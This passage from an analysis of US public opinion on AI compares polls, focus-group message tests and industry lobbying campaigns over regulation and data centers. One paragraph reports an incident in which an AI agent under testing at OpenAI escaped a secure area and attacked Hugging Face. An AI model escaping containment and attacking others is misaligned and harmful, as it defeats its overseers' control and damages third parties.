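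Blue Rose's own figures on jobs should also be read with caution. It found that 56% of people were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job for any reason in that time. As with YouGov's questions about extinction, naming AI seems to have prompted some of the worry. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other.

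### Starting with jobs and ending with catastrophe

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that campaigners may not have to choose between these approaches. The research firm held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions while listening to scripts. The scripts began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation.

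In the first round, Engagious supported the part about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. García Martínez had relied on similar names with British politicians, so an authority that impresses one audience may not persuade another. Participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

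Before the second round, news broke that an AI agent OpenAI was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story and reports that it had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified by it. Messages about existential risk may therefore have done badly in the 2025 test partly because campaigners had no real event to cite.

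Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and it made other changes to the script at the same time, including an open admission that the risk sounded like science fiction. The rounds took place weeks apart, with no control group. The story about Hugging Face probably helped, but nobody can say by how much.

A common fear can make a poor message. The loss of human abilities and connections topped the answers to Pew's open question, but the message that AI makes people dumber did badly in the focus groups, because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. People may tell a pollster that AI is harming people's minds and still feel insulted when a campaigner says it to them. "Dehumanizing" worked much better.

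### What the AI industry tells voters

The campaigns against strict rules have far more money. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections), started with more than $100 million from AI industry backers. Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, promotes federal rules over state ones and doesn't have to name its donors (Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025)).

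Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told CNBC (2025) that there was "broad public demand for congressional action and a uniform national approach to AI". TechNet, the technology industry's trade group, published a poll that month that supports this. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found that 75% of 1,978 registered voters wanted a single national policy on AI development, and 69% were concerned that other countries were moving faster.

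In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, but another 50% wanted states to regulate until Congress passes a law. That means 66% could accept a single national policy in the end, not far from TechNet's 75%. Leamer was therefore roughly right that voters like the idea of national rules. But most of the people who want a national policy apparently don't want Congress to override state laws before it has passed strong ones of its own.

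Build American AI also helps create the impression of demand. Its November 2025 campaign planned to organize 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in a single week. An aide checking the office's log could easily have mistaken them for spontaneous public interest. The group later claimed more than 500,000 grassroots supporters. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, it had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to find them, roughly a dollar each. The advertisements asked people to help "beat China" and keep AI jobs in the United States, so people could sign up without having any opinion about regulation.

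The industry's election advertisements suggest that it doesn't expect praise for AI to win votes. One for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, didn't mention AI directly but referred to promoting American technology investment to beat China (CNN). In New York, a group linked to Leading the Future spent more than $1.5 million attacking the Democrat Alex Bores, partly over his former employer's contracts with the immigration authorities (NBC News). Leading the Future may have avoided AI because it knew how voters felt, or because loyalty to Trump and anger about immigration decide more votes in a primary. In either case, its strategists don't appear to have thought the public was enthusiastic about AI.

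Campaigners would have had good reason to avoid praising AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that AI may be the best thing civilization has ever created and that developing it is a moral obligation. Voters split almost evenly, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. Engagious also tried an optimistic script, and participants didn't believe its claims about health, food and the economy.

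The message about China uses fears that people already have. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes a campaign to pay social media personalities to warn that Chinese AI endangers American jobs and private data. Critics of the industry also talk about these two harms, but the campaign blames China for them. The message may still fail to turn people against regulation. In the focus groups, some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. In May 2026, Fox News found voters almost evenly divided over whether the United States should coordinate with other countries (51%) or act independently (49%). No published experiment seems to have tested whether hearing about China makes people want weaker rules.

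Data centers were a harder issue for the industry. At the end of August 2026, Build American AI, which had about $50 million, announced a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin for building the infrastructure to lead the world in AI while protecting families and communities (Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026)). Two months later, Ohio voters backed data center restrictions in all 21 local measures there. The results don't prove that the group's message failed, because it may not have campaigned on those measures, and the margins might have been larger without it.

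An industry group that wants to build in Ohio might win over more people by accepting rules than by warning them about China. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% of voters preferred to ban data centers from their area when the alternative was a local data center with no rules on its AI. When the alternative came with safety requirements and help for workers who lose their jobs, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow the data center.
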